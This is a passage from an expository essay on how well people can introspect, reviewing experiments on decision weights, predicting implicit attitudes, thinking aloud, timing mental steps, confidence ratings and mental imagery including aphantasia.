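Accurate reports might still come from inference, since a person who notices that she keeps choosing the larger home can conclude that she cares about size, just as a stranger could. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each of 421 observers with a decider. The observers saw both options in every pair, learned which one the decider had picked, and had to press the same button as the decider, whereas Nisbett and Bellows's observers had never seen the job application they were asked about. Morris's observers also earned a bonus for accuracy, unlike the deciders.

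The deciders still did better than the observers. For homes, the average correlation was 0.80 for deciders and about 0.63 for observers; for films, it was 0.57 and about 0.32. Deciders were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to identify the whole method correctly.

This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that is hard to work out from the choices themselves, but they may not have learned it by introspecting while they chose. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone from Manhattan who knows that she will put up with a small home to get a good location. She could have said so before the experiment started. The researchers argue against this explanation because observers did no better when they resembled their decider in traits such as age and race, and deciders with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Neither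 result rules it out, since two women of the same age and background can have very different feelings about kitchens, and people don't need much experience of choosing homes to know that they hate noise. Asking people for their weights before they made any choices would show how much they already knew.

People may also have known their method because they had chosen it. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say that questions would follow. With 100 similar choices ahead, many people probably settled on a rule such as "take the bigger one". Someone who remembers adopting a rule doesn't need to detect the process behind her choices. The results also fit Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves as an observer would, but with more evidence.

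People reported what influenced their choices and their broad strategy for combining those influences, but not the underlying computation. Some models describe a choice as a race in which support for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold, and these models differ on whether earlier support fades along the way. Morris and colleagues did not ask people about such details and doubt that anyone could report them. A correct report of weights also doesn't show that the brain multiplies anything. A woman choosing a home can know that size mattered about three times as much to her as the kitchen without knowing how her brain produced that difference.

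### Studies that found less self-knowledge

The psychologists Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer used a similar method in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had people make 14 choices among sets of three imaginary schools and then say what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute, such as graduation rate. Across four studies, the average correlations between these stated weights and the weights fitted to people's choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Measurement error alone would have kept the correlations below 1, so the researchers simulated choosers who followed the stated weights exactly. For these simulated choosers, the correlation was about 0.79. Parents of secondary-school children were no more accurate about their weights than other people.

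These figures measure something different from those of Morris and colleagues, which look much better. If everyone cares more about size than about the garden, and everyone says so, each person's own correlation across attributes will be high. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and checked whether people who reported weighting it more heavily than others had actually done so. That is a harder test, because people can't do well on it just by knowing what most people want. They also do worse if they mean different things by "30 per cent".

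The number of choices may matter too. In a companion paper, *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (2024), Cash and Oppenheimer argue that making people choose 100 times or more tires them and pushes them towards relying on a single attribute, which they might not do in ordinary life. They make this criticism of the older studies, but it applies equally to the study by Morris and colleagues, where half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, a rule simple enough to report easily.

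However, 14 choices provide limited evidence of someone's real weights. In the companion paper, 239 people chose among homes on one day and again a day or two later. The weights fitted to their first set of choices predicted 84 per cent of the second set, while the weights they had stated on the first day predicted 82 per cent. Both figures are high partly because almost any sensible weights would predict many of these choices. So when a report and a model disagree, the report isn't necessarily wrong. Cash and Oppenheimer think much of the difference between the two days' fitted weights arose because people applied their preferences inconsistently. If so, someone may describe her lasting preferences correctly but misdescribe the weights she used in a particular set of choices.

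*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber 2026), an undergraduate thesis on food choices, found a more extreme result. Only 12.9 per cent of its 471 participants named as most important the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, which is close to chance with nine attributes. But each person made only 27 choices, and for more than half of the participants Farber could not identify a systematic strategy, so the study cannot show that those people's accounts of how they chose were mistaken.

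### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

People find it harder to report their attitude towards a group than their preference for large kitchens, partly because the causes of the attitude aren't listed for them on a screen. Psychologists often measure such attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, in which a person sorts faces and words as fast as possible using two keys. In one part, she might press the same key for White faces and pleasant words, and in another, the same key for Black faces and pleasant words. If she is faster in the first part, psychologists say she has an implicit preference for White people. Many psychologists used to regard such preferences as unconscious, partly because the scores often differ from what people say they feel.

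In 2014 the psychologist Adam Hahn and his colleagues asked people to predict their scores on five tests before taking them. The tests compared Black, Asian and Latino people with White people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. According to *Awareness and Calibration*, a later study of such predictions, the typical correlation between a person's five predictions and five scores was 0.65. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 replications and found an average correlation of 0.56 after correction. Predictions were better in laboratories (0.61) than online (0.37).

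Knowing which groups most people favour would help anyone make such predictions, but it does not seem to fully explain their accuracy. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, repeated the experiment with tests of gender stereotypes. People's predictions of their own scores were more accurate than either the predictions of randomly chosen others or the normal pattern for the population.

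People can predict which of their scores will be higher than others and still misjudge every score. Goedderz (2023) notes that the same participants systematically underestimated and mislabelled their results. This helps to explain why people who can predict the pattern are often surprised by their scores.

The philosopher Jules Holroyd has suggested that people infer these attitudes from their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still*, an article on implicit bias and belief, replies that the participants had not yet taken the test, so they had no behaviour on it to observe. But they could have relied on earlier behaviour. For example, a man who has often felt himself tense up around strangers of another race has some idea of how he will score.

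Morris, who led the study of homes and films, examined the mechanism and scope of these predictions with the psychologist Benedek Kurdi in a large project published in 2023. A difficulty remained because people already know a lot about familiar groups, including how they consciously feel about them. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, therefore gave people new attitudes in the laboratory. They designed the learning to push people's stated feelings one way and their implicit feelings the other. If people can introspect on an implicit attitude, their predictions should have followed it.

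People's predictions of their test results followed their stated feelings. An earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, describes eight experiments with 6,794 people. The standardised coefficient relating predictions to test results was 0.35 when a person's implicit and stated attitudes pointed the same way, but only 0.06, close to zero, when they pointed in opposite ways.

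This is the strongest evidence so far that people predict their scores by inference, because it separates two sources of knowledge that normally occur together. It doesn't prove that people do the same for attitudes they have held for decades, which may produce feelings strong enough to notice. A small study also provides some evidence against inference. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, showed 204 people a new stimulus either 30 times, too briefly for them to notice it, or not at all. Only those shown the stimulus predicted their implicit attitudes accurately. They cannot have relied on memories of seeing it, but they may have consciously liked it a little more and predicted their scores from that.

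### Reasons on display and influences nobody noticed

People can say how much a kitchen mattered to their choice of home, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not say that position had affected their choice of stockings. The tasks differed in what people had to think about. The homes came with a list of nine sensible reasons for choosing them, and to give weight to the kitchen, a participant normally had to read its rating and think about it. The shoppers did not need to think about position for it to affect them, nor did the students who learned "ocean–moon" need to connect it with detergent.

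Morris and colleagues' experiments also could not have revealed a failure like the shoppers'. The ratings they analysed covered only the nine attributes, so the ratings could not show whether people had overlooked any other influence. The researchers shuffled the positions of the homes, which would have turned a mild preference for the right-hand side into random noise, and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. These precautions are sensible for measuring how much someone cares about kitchens, but they remove the effect of position, which the shoppers had missed.

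So people may be quite accurate about the reasons they considered and still be wrong about why they chose as they did. A woman choosing a home could say correctly that size mattered three times as much to her as the kitchen, without realising that it mattered so much because it was at the top of the list. Real homes don't come with a list, and Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of attributes that nobody lists for them.

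They suggest an experiment that would combine the two kinds of study. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh the attributes of their options. A researcher could add such a cue partway through a series of choices, fit a model to the choices before and after, and ask participants how their weights had changed. The participants could not work out the answer from what they already knew about their tastes. If they answered correctly and observers of the same choices did not, it would be much harder to deny that the participants had introspected.

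## Thinking aloud, timing one's own mental steps and rating confidence

The people choosing homes and films made 100 choices before describing how they had chosen, so they could have worked out some of the answers from their own behaviour. Psychologists can shorten this delay by asking people to speak while they think, or to report something simple about a decision, such as how long it took, as soon as they have made it. They can then check many of these reports against a clock, an eye-tracker or a list of right answers.

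### What a person can say while thinking

In a think-aloud study, a person says whatever comes to mind while she works on a problem. Ericsson and Simon use a model of memory in which she can report only what is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, or what she can retrieve into it from long-term memory.

The model predicts where a spoken record will have gaps. Recognising a familiar face or word may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and, like retrieving a well-known fact, leaves only the result in short-term memory. A slower search can leave more behind, so someone who spends half a minute trying one cue after another to remember a name can report the cues. In general, Ericsson and Simon expect people to report steps that last a second or two, but not quicker ones.

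People also report fewer of their mental steps as a skill becomes practised. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes it run about ten times as fast but leaves its intermediate results unavailable. They cite a 1935 experiment in which people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same way. When an anagram had more than one solution, people chose the one that fitted the pattern, yet they did not report any pattern. They did notice the pattern when the scrambling was more complicated.

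An expert may therefore have less to say than a beginner about routine steps, but much expert thinking is slow enough to report. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) describe how the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move in unfamiliar positions. In studies like this, experts talk about planning and weighing different courses of action.

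### One multiplication, spoken aloud

Ericsson (1987), in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement*, prints the record of a person mentally multiplying 36 by 24. The table gives the main steps.

| Part of the sum | What the person said | What went unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| 36 × 4 | "4 times 6 is 24", "carry the 2", then 12, 14 and 144 | How 4 times 6 gave 24, and that 14 is 12 plus the carried 2 |
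| 36 × 20 | 0, then 12, "carry the 1", 6, 7 and 720 | Why the 0 came first, and that 7 is 6 plus the carried 1 |
| 144 + 720 | "144 plus 72", then 6 and 864 | The additions that gave the 4 and the 8 |

This is good evidence that the person multiplied by the units, multiplied by the tens and added the results, as taught in schools. Someone who had multiplied 36 by 25 and then subtracted 36 would have said "900" along the way.

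The words make sense only to someone who knows how such sums work. Taken literally, "144 plus 72" is 216, so the person must have lined up the 72 one column to the left. Ericsson and Simon advise investigators to work out beforehand which sequences of steps could solve the problem, then see which one fits the words.

As the model predicts, the record doesn't show how "4 times 6" became 24. It also doesn't show what form the thought took, because the person never mentions seeing the digits in columns or hearing them. Ericsson prints another record in which a woman works out how many windows there are in her parents' house. She counts three in the living room, three in her own room and so on, up to 28. She probably pictured the rooms, but she doesn't say so. This is partly because people who think aloud are told to express their thoughts, not describe them. Thinking aloud may therefore be a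 good way to recover the steps of a calculation but reveal little about what the calculation was like.

Ericsson and a colleague found that people thinking aloud speak in bursts, at 100 to 150 words a minute, with longer silences in between, so even a talkative person is silent most of the time. People also tend to stop talking when a problem becomes very demanding, so the record may be least detailed where an investigator most wants to know what happened.

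### Whether people report the steps they took

Even when people report sensible steps in their thinking, they could still be reconstructing them afterwards. In 1978 the psychologists Hamilton and Sanford tested such reports by timing people as they judged whether two letters were in alphabetical order. People are usually faster when the letters are far apart, as with C and T, than when they are close. After each judgement, Hamilton and Sanford asked whether the person had silently run through part of the alphabet.

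The more letters people said they had run through, the longer they had taken. They reported running through letters more often when the two letters were close together. When they reported not running through any, the distance between the two letters didn't affect their speed. The reports showed that people were mixing two methods, one quick and one slow, whereas average times alone would have suggested a single process that gradually slows down as the letters get closer.

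People could have noticed that they were slow and concluded that they must have recited some letters. That would explain why longer reports went with longer times. It less naturally explains why the letter where they said they had started reciting seemed to depend on how they had grouped the letters when they learned the alphabet as children.

Until recently, few researchers could collect think-aloud records from more than a handful of people, because someone had to transcribe and classify every remark. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used speech-recognition software and an AI language model to do this work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. The language model turned each transcript into a map of the player's search for a solution. If someone with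 8, 3, 5 and 4 says "eight threes are 24, and five minus four is one", the map goes from those four numbers to 24, 5 and 4, then to 24 and 1. Two of the researchers needed more than eight hours to map 50 transcripts by hand. The language model mapped all 4,947 in less than two hours, although it agreed with the researchers somewhat less well than they agreed with each other.

The maps show habits that a list of right and wrong answers would not. Players returned to the same sequences of two or three operations far more often than a program making random legal moves. They set themselves an intermediate target in only 9 per cent of games, usually a pair of numbers that multiply to 24. But any theory of how people search could easily do better than a random program, and Wurgaft and colleagues did not use the maps to choose between rival theories. They also had to discard about a fifth of the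 recordings because the players had said nothing relevant.

In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used transcripts to choose between models. They had 72 people think aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model then wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, using either the choices alone or the choices and the transcript. The researchers tested the programs on 10 choices the language model had not seen. The transcript improved the predictions for about 60 per cent of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

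For 69 per cent of people, the best program with the transcript belonged to a different class from the best program without it. Most often, the class changed from programs that compare the values of the two gambles directly to programs that first combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. This suggests that people's words contain information about how they decide that is hard to recover from a few choices. However, Xie and colleagues do not report how often the class would change if the language model worked from the same choices twice, so part of the 69 per cent may be noise. The two classes are also similar enough that a person could move from one to the other without much change in how they think.

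### Whether speaking changes the thinking

Comte's worry that observing a thought will disturb it also applies to thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon predict that the disturbance depends on what people have to say. Speaking words already in mind should change nothing. Putting an image into words should take extra time but not change the order of thoughts. Giving reasons should change the thinking itself, because people have to come up with reasons they would not otherwise have considered.

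In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (an average correlation of −0.03), though it tended to slow them down. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who stayed silent. For example, in a 1962 experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs, people who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions, so their explanations would be a poor guide to how people solve the puzzle when nobody asks for reasons.

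Thinking aloud can affect performance on some tasks even if its average effect is near zero. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler and his colleagues reported in 1993 that it made people worse at insight problems, where the solution seems to arrive suddenly, but not at problems they could solve step by step. Later studies have not always found this effect.

People can get the same score while thinking differently, so Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether thinking aloud changed which games were hard. It apparently did not, since success rates across games correlated about as closely between talkers and silent players as between two groups of talkers. The talkers solved 49 per cent of the games and the silent players 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But with only 60 silent players, the experiment could not rule out that thinking aloud slightly lowered the success rate.

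Thinking aloud seems to alter people's sense of time, even though it can leave their solutions to a puzzle unaffected. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2015), in *Thinking Aloud Influences Perceived Time*, had 32 people solve code-breaking puzzles and estimate how long each had taken. Those who worked in silence overestimated the time by 94 per cent on average, and those who thought aloud by 47 per cent.

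### How long a decision seems to take

People are much better at judging how long their own quick decisions take, at least when they make one decision at a time. In 2008 Gabriela Corallo, Jérôme Sackur and colleagues asked people to estimate their response time after each trial of a simple task. The estimates closely tracked the real times.

They then gave people two tasks in quick succession. People can usually make only one decision of this kind at a time, so the second has to wait. Suppose a person needs 100 milliseconds to see a number and another 350 to judge it and press a key. If nothing else is going on, she responds after 450 milliseconds. If the number appears while she is still deciding about a tone, her decision about the number may have to wait 250 milliseconds, and she responds after 700. Corallo and colleagues found that people left this wait out of their estimates of their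 response times entirely, so the woman would say she had taken about as long in both cases.

In 2010 Sébastien Marti, Sackur and colleagues asked people for eight estimates after every trial, covering when each signal appeared, when they decided and when they responded. Most estimates were quite accurate. The main exception was again the wait, because people thought the second signal appeared later than it did, as if it had appeared only when they were free to deal with it.

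Participants were wrong about when the second signal appeared, but they may have been right about when they first experienced it. If awareness of that signal starts late, they experienced no wait that they could report. Marti and colleagues favour this interpretation, but the clock cannot confirm it because it records when the signal came on, not when the person became aware of it. The psychologists Donna Bryce and Daniel Bratzke have argued instead that people base such estimates on how difficult a trial felt. Difficulty and duration usually go together, so someone who judged only difficulty would often seem to have an accurate sense of time.

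### Reports of where one looked and what one searched

Eye movements can show whether people know how they searched for something. In 2015 Marti and two colleagues recorded people's eye movements while they searched for a target on a screen, then asked them to retrace where they had looked. People correctly reported some of their eye movements and missed others, especially when they had made many. They also reported some they had never made.

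Those reports were not necessarily invented. People can shift their attention without moving their eyes, and Marti and colleagues found signs that participants were sometimes reporting these shifts. If so, comparing the reports with eye movements was the wrong way to test their accuracy.

Memory searches leave no eye movements to record, but response times give some evidence of how they proceed. In *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, Reyes and Sackur (2018) showed 18 people six consonants one after another, then showed them two of the six and asked which had come later. People answer faster when the later letter was nearer the end of the list, which suggests that they search backwards and stop when they reach that letter. After each answer, participants rated how many letters they had scanned, on a scale from none to all. They reported scanning fewer letters when the correct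 one was nearer the end. The position of the other letter affected neither their speed nor their reports.

They took no longer to answer the question about scanning when the correct letter was further back, which suggests that they did not get the answer right by going through the list again when asked. They might instead have noticed how long the decision took and guessed the number of letters from that. Reyes and Sackur calculated that response times could account for 68 per cent of the link between a letter's position and people's reports. The remaining 32 per cent is evidence that people knew something more about the search than how long it took, though perhaps only how hard it felt.

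### Timing the urge to move

In the best-known experiment on introspective timing, in 1983, the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But electrodes on the scalp showed that a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, had begun about 550 milliseconds before movements that people had not planned.

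Many readers concluded that the brain starts an action about a third of a second before the person decides to act, which is justified only if people can time an urge to within a few tenths of a second. Libet tested their timing by giving them weak pulses on the skin at unpredictable moments and asking when they had felt them. Their answers were off by only about 50 milliseconds on average. So they could use the clock, but an urge may not begin as abruptly as a pulse, and no instrument can show when the person should have felt it.

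Later experiments found that people partly work out the time of an urge from what happens afterwards. In 2007 Hakwan Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to a part of the brain involved in planning movement. Even when the pulse came 200 milliseconds after the movement, people reported an earlier intention than they otherwise would have. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham had people press a button and played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds later, which made them think they had pressed it later than they had. The later the beep, the later they said they had decided to press, even though the beep came too late to change the decision.

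These shifts show that people do not simply read the time of the urge off the clock, but they are much smaller than the gap Libet found, so they do not show that people decide before the readiness potential begins. Researchers also dispute what the readiness potential means. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued in 2012 that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that people move when it crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings lined up at the moment of movement would then produce a gradual rise, even if nothing that could be called a decision happened until near the end.

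### Seeing something and being willing to say so

Whether someone says "I saw it" depends on both what she could see and how sure she needs to be before she says yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose an experimenter shows a very faint light on half the trials and nothing on the rest. The person's visual system is noisy, so she has some evidence of a light even when there isn't one. The theory assumes that she says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a level she has set, called her criterion.

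If H is the proportion of lights to which she says yes, and F is the proportion of blank trials on which she wrongly says yes, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is her sensitivity, c is her criterion, and z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

| | Says yes to a light | Says yes to a blank | d′ | c |
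|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |

Anna reports many more of the lights than Ben, but the two are equally good at telling a light from a blank. Ben is more cautious. An experimenter who showed them only real lights would probably conclude that Anna could see better.

We can't tell from either number what Ben experiences when a light appears and he says no. He may see a faint glimmer and decide that it isn't enough, or he may see nothing. Sensitivity measures how much information about the light affects his answers, and some of that information might never become conscious.

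An experimenter can ask how sure a person is of each answer and check whether she is surer when she is right. One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that her ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that she rated every correct answer higher than every wrong one. Someone who is overconfident about every answer can still score well if she is more confident when she is right.

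In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues used this kind of measure with 32 people. On each trial the participants saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch that stood out, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer kept adjusting the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 per cent of the time, because people generally spot their mistakes more easily in an easy task. Some people's confidence still tracked their accuracy much better than others'. Those people tended to have more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain.

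Sackur describes this as discovering the neural basis of metacognitive monitoring, but a correlation across 32 brains does not show what the region does. Fleming and colleagues later found that patients with damage to the region were worse at judging their own perceptual decisions but no worse at judging their memories. This strengthens the case that the region is involved in monitoring, and also suggests that monitoring does not all happen in one brain region.

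Someone whose confidence ratings are accurate knows something about her answers, but she may not know how she reached them. She may not even need evidence that only she has. If slow answers are more often wrong, she could lower her rating whenever she was slow, and an observer with a stopwatch could do the same. Sackur notes that researchers still do not know whether monitoring these simple decisions and understanding one's own motives and character belong on a single continuum.

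### People who report noticing nothing

People who concentrate on one thing often fail to report something else in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In a typical experiment, participants judge for several trials which arm of a cross is longer. Then an unexpected shape appears beside the cross, and the experimenter asks whether they noticed anything unusual. Researchers have usually assumed that those who say no did not see the shape.

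Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips tested this in a series of experiments published in 2025. They added a group who were shown no unexpected shape, to count false reports of noticing one, and asked everyone to guess details such as which side the shape had been on. People who said they had noticed nothing still guessed correctly more often than chance. As a group, participants were also biased towards saying no, as Ben is.

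A person can be surprised only once, so these results describe groups. Suppose 60 of 100 people who said they noticed nothing pick the correct side, when guessing would give 50. Perhaps 20 knew the side and the other 80 guessed, or perhaps all 100 leaned very slightly towards the correct side. In either case, some may have glimpsed the shape but doubted whether it counted as unusual, while others may have used information they never experienced, and a correct guess does not show which happened.

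## Questionnaires about mental imagery, checked against performance and the brain

When Külpe and Titchener's students disagreed about whether thinking requires images, nobody had an independent sign that a person was having one. Psychologists now have several possible signs, and can use them to check the reports of people who say they see nothing in their mind's eye. Remembering a room can feel like looking at a picture of it, which raises the harder question of whether the mind stores the room as something like a picture.

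### From Galton's breakfast table to the modern questionnaire

In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to think of that morning's breakfast table and say whether the image was as bright as the real scene, whether all the objects were sharp at once, and whether the colours of the toast and mustard were distinct and natural. Most of the scientists he first questioned said that they had no mental images and had always taken talk of the mind's eye for a figure of speech. Many people he met in general society said that they saw such pictures all the time, and were surprised that he doubted them.

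Galton then ranked written answers from 100 men by how vivid their images seemed. The man in fifth place said that everything in his picture was "as bright as the actual scene". The last man wrote, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it." Galton compared his method to lining men up by height without a ruler, but anyone can see which of two men is taller, and Galton could compare only descriptions. The man in 89th place called his image "dim and indistinct", then listed the split herrings, broiled chickens, bacon, rolls and marmalade and said he knew where everyone had sat. He may have had a faint image and a good memory, or his image may have been as clear as other men's and he judged it more strictly.

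Most researchers now use the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, or VVIQ, which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. It has 16 items in four groups. In one group, people picture a rising sun and rate how clearly they see details of the scene, such as a rainbow. A rating of 1 means they have no image and only know that they are thinking of the thing, and 5 means the image is as vivid as normal vision. Totals run from 16 to 80.

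People with very different imagery can get the same total score. Someone who rates all sixteen items 2, "vague and dim", scores 32. Someone who sees the four sunrise items perfectly and nothing for the other twelve also scores 32, with four 5s and twelve 1s. Researchers often count anyone who scores 32 or less as lacking imagery, though some set the limit at 25 or 23.

### Why the mind seemed to use pictures

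A road map and a table of mileages can record the same distances between towns in different formats. The map uses distances on paper to represent distances on the ground, whereas the table lists them as numbers. According to the picture theory of imagery, mental images are more like the map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes that the word "image" itself suggests a picture, and that most experts and most laymen probably still accept some form of the theory.

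In the 1970s psychologists began looking for evidence of this format in how long people took to answer. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight people 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed an object made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. People had to decide as fast as they could whether the two objects in each pair had the same shape or were mirror images.

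When the objects had the same shape and faced the same way, people took about one second. The time rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. On average, every extra 60 degrees added about a second. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object until it matched the other, and that they could turn it no faster than a certain speed. They also said they could imagine turning it in depth as easily as in the plane of the page, and their times were about the same for both.

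The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues found a similar pattern in 1978 when people scanned an imagined map. People memorised a drawing of an invented island with seven landmarks, such as a hut and a well. They then pictured the island, concentrated on one landmark, and heard the name of another. They imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The time they took again rose almost linearly with the distance between the landmarks on the map. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) later developed a theory in which images have a spatial layout.

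### Pylyshyn's reply

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, argues that neither the experience of imagery nor response times show that images are like pictures. A woman who "examines her image" of a dog is thinking about how a dog would look, and she may notice that it has floppy ears. This tells her about the dog she is imagining, but not about the form in which her brain represents it, since a written description can also represent a dog with floppy ears.

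Pylyshyn then explains the times by what people know about seeing. Someone asked to imagine a speck crossing an island takes this as a request to act out what would happen if she were watching a real speck. She knows that a speck takes more time to travel farther, so she waits longer before pressing the button. She doesn't need to do this deliberately or be able to state the knowledge she is using, which is why Pylyshyn calls it tacit.

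He compares her to a sealed box that gives out long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after the sequence long, short, long, short. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". An engineer who opened the box would find no part that causes the pattern. If English spelling changed, the same box would produce a different pattern.

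If distance affects scanning times because of the way the brain stores images, the effect should remain whatever people are trying to do. But when Pylyshyn used tasks that gave people no reason to imagine their attention moving across the scene, they took no longer for distant places than for near ones.

Pylyshyn's explanation fits the island experiment better than the cube experiment. Kosslyn's participants were told to imagine a journey, but Shepard and Metzler's only had to answer quickly, so they had no reason to act out a slow rotation if they could avoid it. In a reply to Pylyshyn, Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) say that tacit knowledge cannot be the whole explanation and complain that it is unclear what theory he would replace theirs with. Pylyshyn admits that he doesn't really believe imagery is the same as other reasoning, and says only that nobody has yet shown how it differs.

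Even if people do rotate something, it need not be a picture. A computer could store the corners of each object as a list of numbers and recalculate them two degrees at a time. It would need 30 steps for 60 degrees and 60 steps for 120, so its times would also rise in a straight line with the angle. The participants' account of turning one object at a limited speed fits their times very well, but it describes only the steps they took, which could be carried out on either a picture or a list of numbers.

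### What brain scans added

Brain scans seemed likely to settle the matter because the early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, is laid out rather like a map. Neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points on its surface. If imagining a letter produced activity in the shape of that letter, there would be something like a picture in the brain.

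Researchers have found such activity. In *Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex* (2019), they used scans of this area to reconstruct the letters people were imagining, and found that the layout of the activity closely matched the layout during seeing. *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* (2019) reports that activity in the same area in the ten seconds before people began to imagine something predicted whether they would call the image vivid. The predictions were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because people had not yet formed the image, this activity could not have come from rating it.

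However, a computer's ability to decode a letter from activity in the cortex does not show that the rest of the brain interprets that activity in the same way. Pylyshyn (2003) points out that picture theorists need to show this, because they explain scanning and other effects by supposing that the visual system interprets the pattern. The pattern also seems unlikely to be what people mentally rotate when they compare Shepard and Metzler's objects, since the cortical map is flat, yet people rotate the objects in depth as easily as in the plane.

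It is also unclear how much imagery depends on the early visual cortex. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) cites an experiment in which Kosslyn and colleagues stimulated the area and concluded that it helps cause imagery. But the review also cites Paolo Bartolomeo, who thinks the left fusiform gyrus, further along the visual pathway, matters more, and Nadine Dijkstra, who concluded that imagery can involve the early visual cortex but does not always.

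### Testing people who report no images

In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues introduced the word "aphantasia" for having little or no voluntary visual imagery. Between 1 and 4 per cent of people report it. Many of them, like Galton's scientists, assume for decades that other people's talk of mental pictures is a metaphor.

The best-known test of such reports uses binocular rivalry. If one eye sees red horizontal stripes and the other sees green vertical stripes, people usually see one set at a time instead of a mixture. Most people are more likely to see the red stripes first if they have just imagined them. In *The blind mind* (2018), Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found almost none of this priming in 15 people with aphantasia. In *Revisiting the blind mind* (2024), they reached the same conclusion with more than 50.

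Pupil size provides a second test, since pupils shrink in bright light and people cannot easily control them. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, showed people bright or dark triangles and later asked them to imagine the same shapes. In 42 people with ordinary imagery, the pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. The difference was larger on the trials that each person rated as more vivid. The 18 people with aphantasia showed no reliable difference, although their pupils reacted normally to real triangles. Their pupils were also wider when they tried to imagine four triangles instead of one, which is a sign of effort, so they were probably still trying to do the task.

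These tests support the reports of groups much better than those of individuals. Pupils differed at least slightly in the expected direction in 7 of the 18 people with aphantasia and 38 of the 42 others. Kay and colleagues also included only people with aphantasia who showed little rivalry priming, which made it more likely that the second test would agree with the first.

Monzel, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Why indecisive trials matter*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only 0.29 between rivalry priming and reported vividness. They say the priming test can separate groups but is too weak to classify individuals. It may not work at all among people who all report some imagery. Bouyer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Objective priming from pre-imagining inputs*, found that priming in such a group did not predict how intense people said their images were.

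People doing the rivalry test also have to say which stripes they saw, and imagining red may make them more likely to say "red" when they are unsure. Welker and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodiversity in mental simulation*, avoided this problem by tracking the automatic eye movements that reveal which of two moving patterns a person is seeing. They found that priming people with a concept affected what they saw, but forming a visual image did not. If later studies confirm this result, rivalry priming may measure something other than the strength of a mental picture. The pupil results would then be the better evidence that people who report no mental images have none.

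### Doing the tasks without the pictures

People with aphantasia do well at tasks that seem to need mental images. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, reviews a study in which they mentally rotated objects like Shepard and Metzler's as accurately as other people, and their response times rose with the angle in the same way. Those with the lowest possible VVIQ score were somewhat slower. In another study, Knight and colleagues showed people a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with a different pattern, and asked them nine seconds later which way the stripes had tilted. They showed the patch so briefly to stop people from memorising the tilt in words, such as "two o'clock". People with aphantasia still did as well as everyone else.

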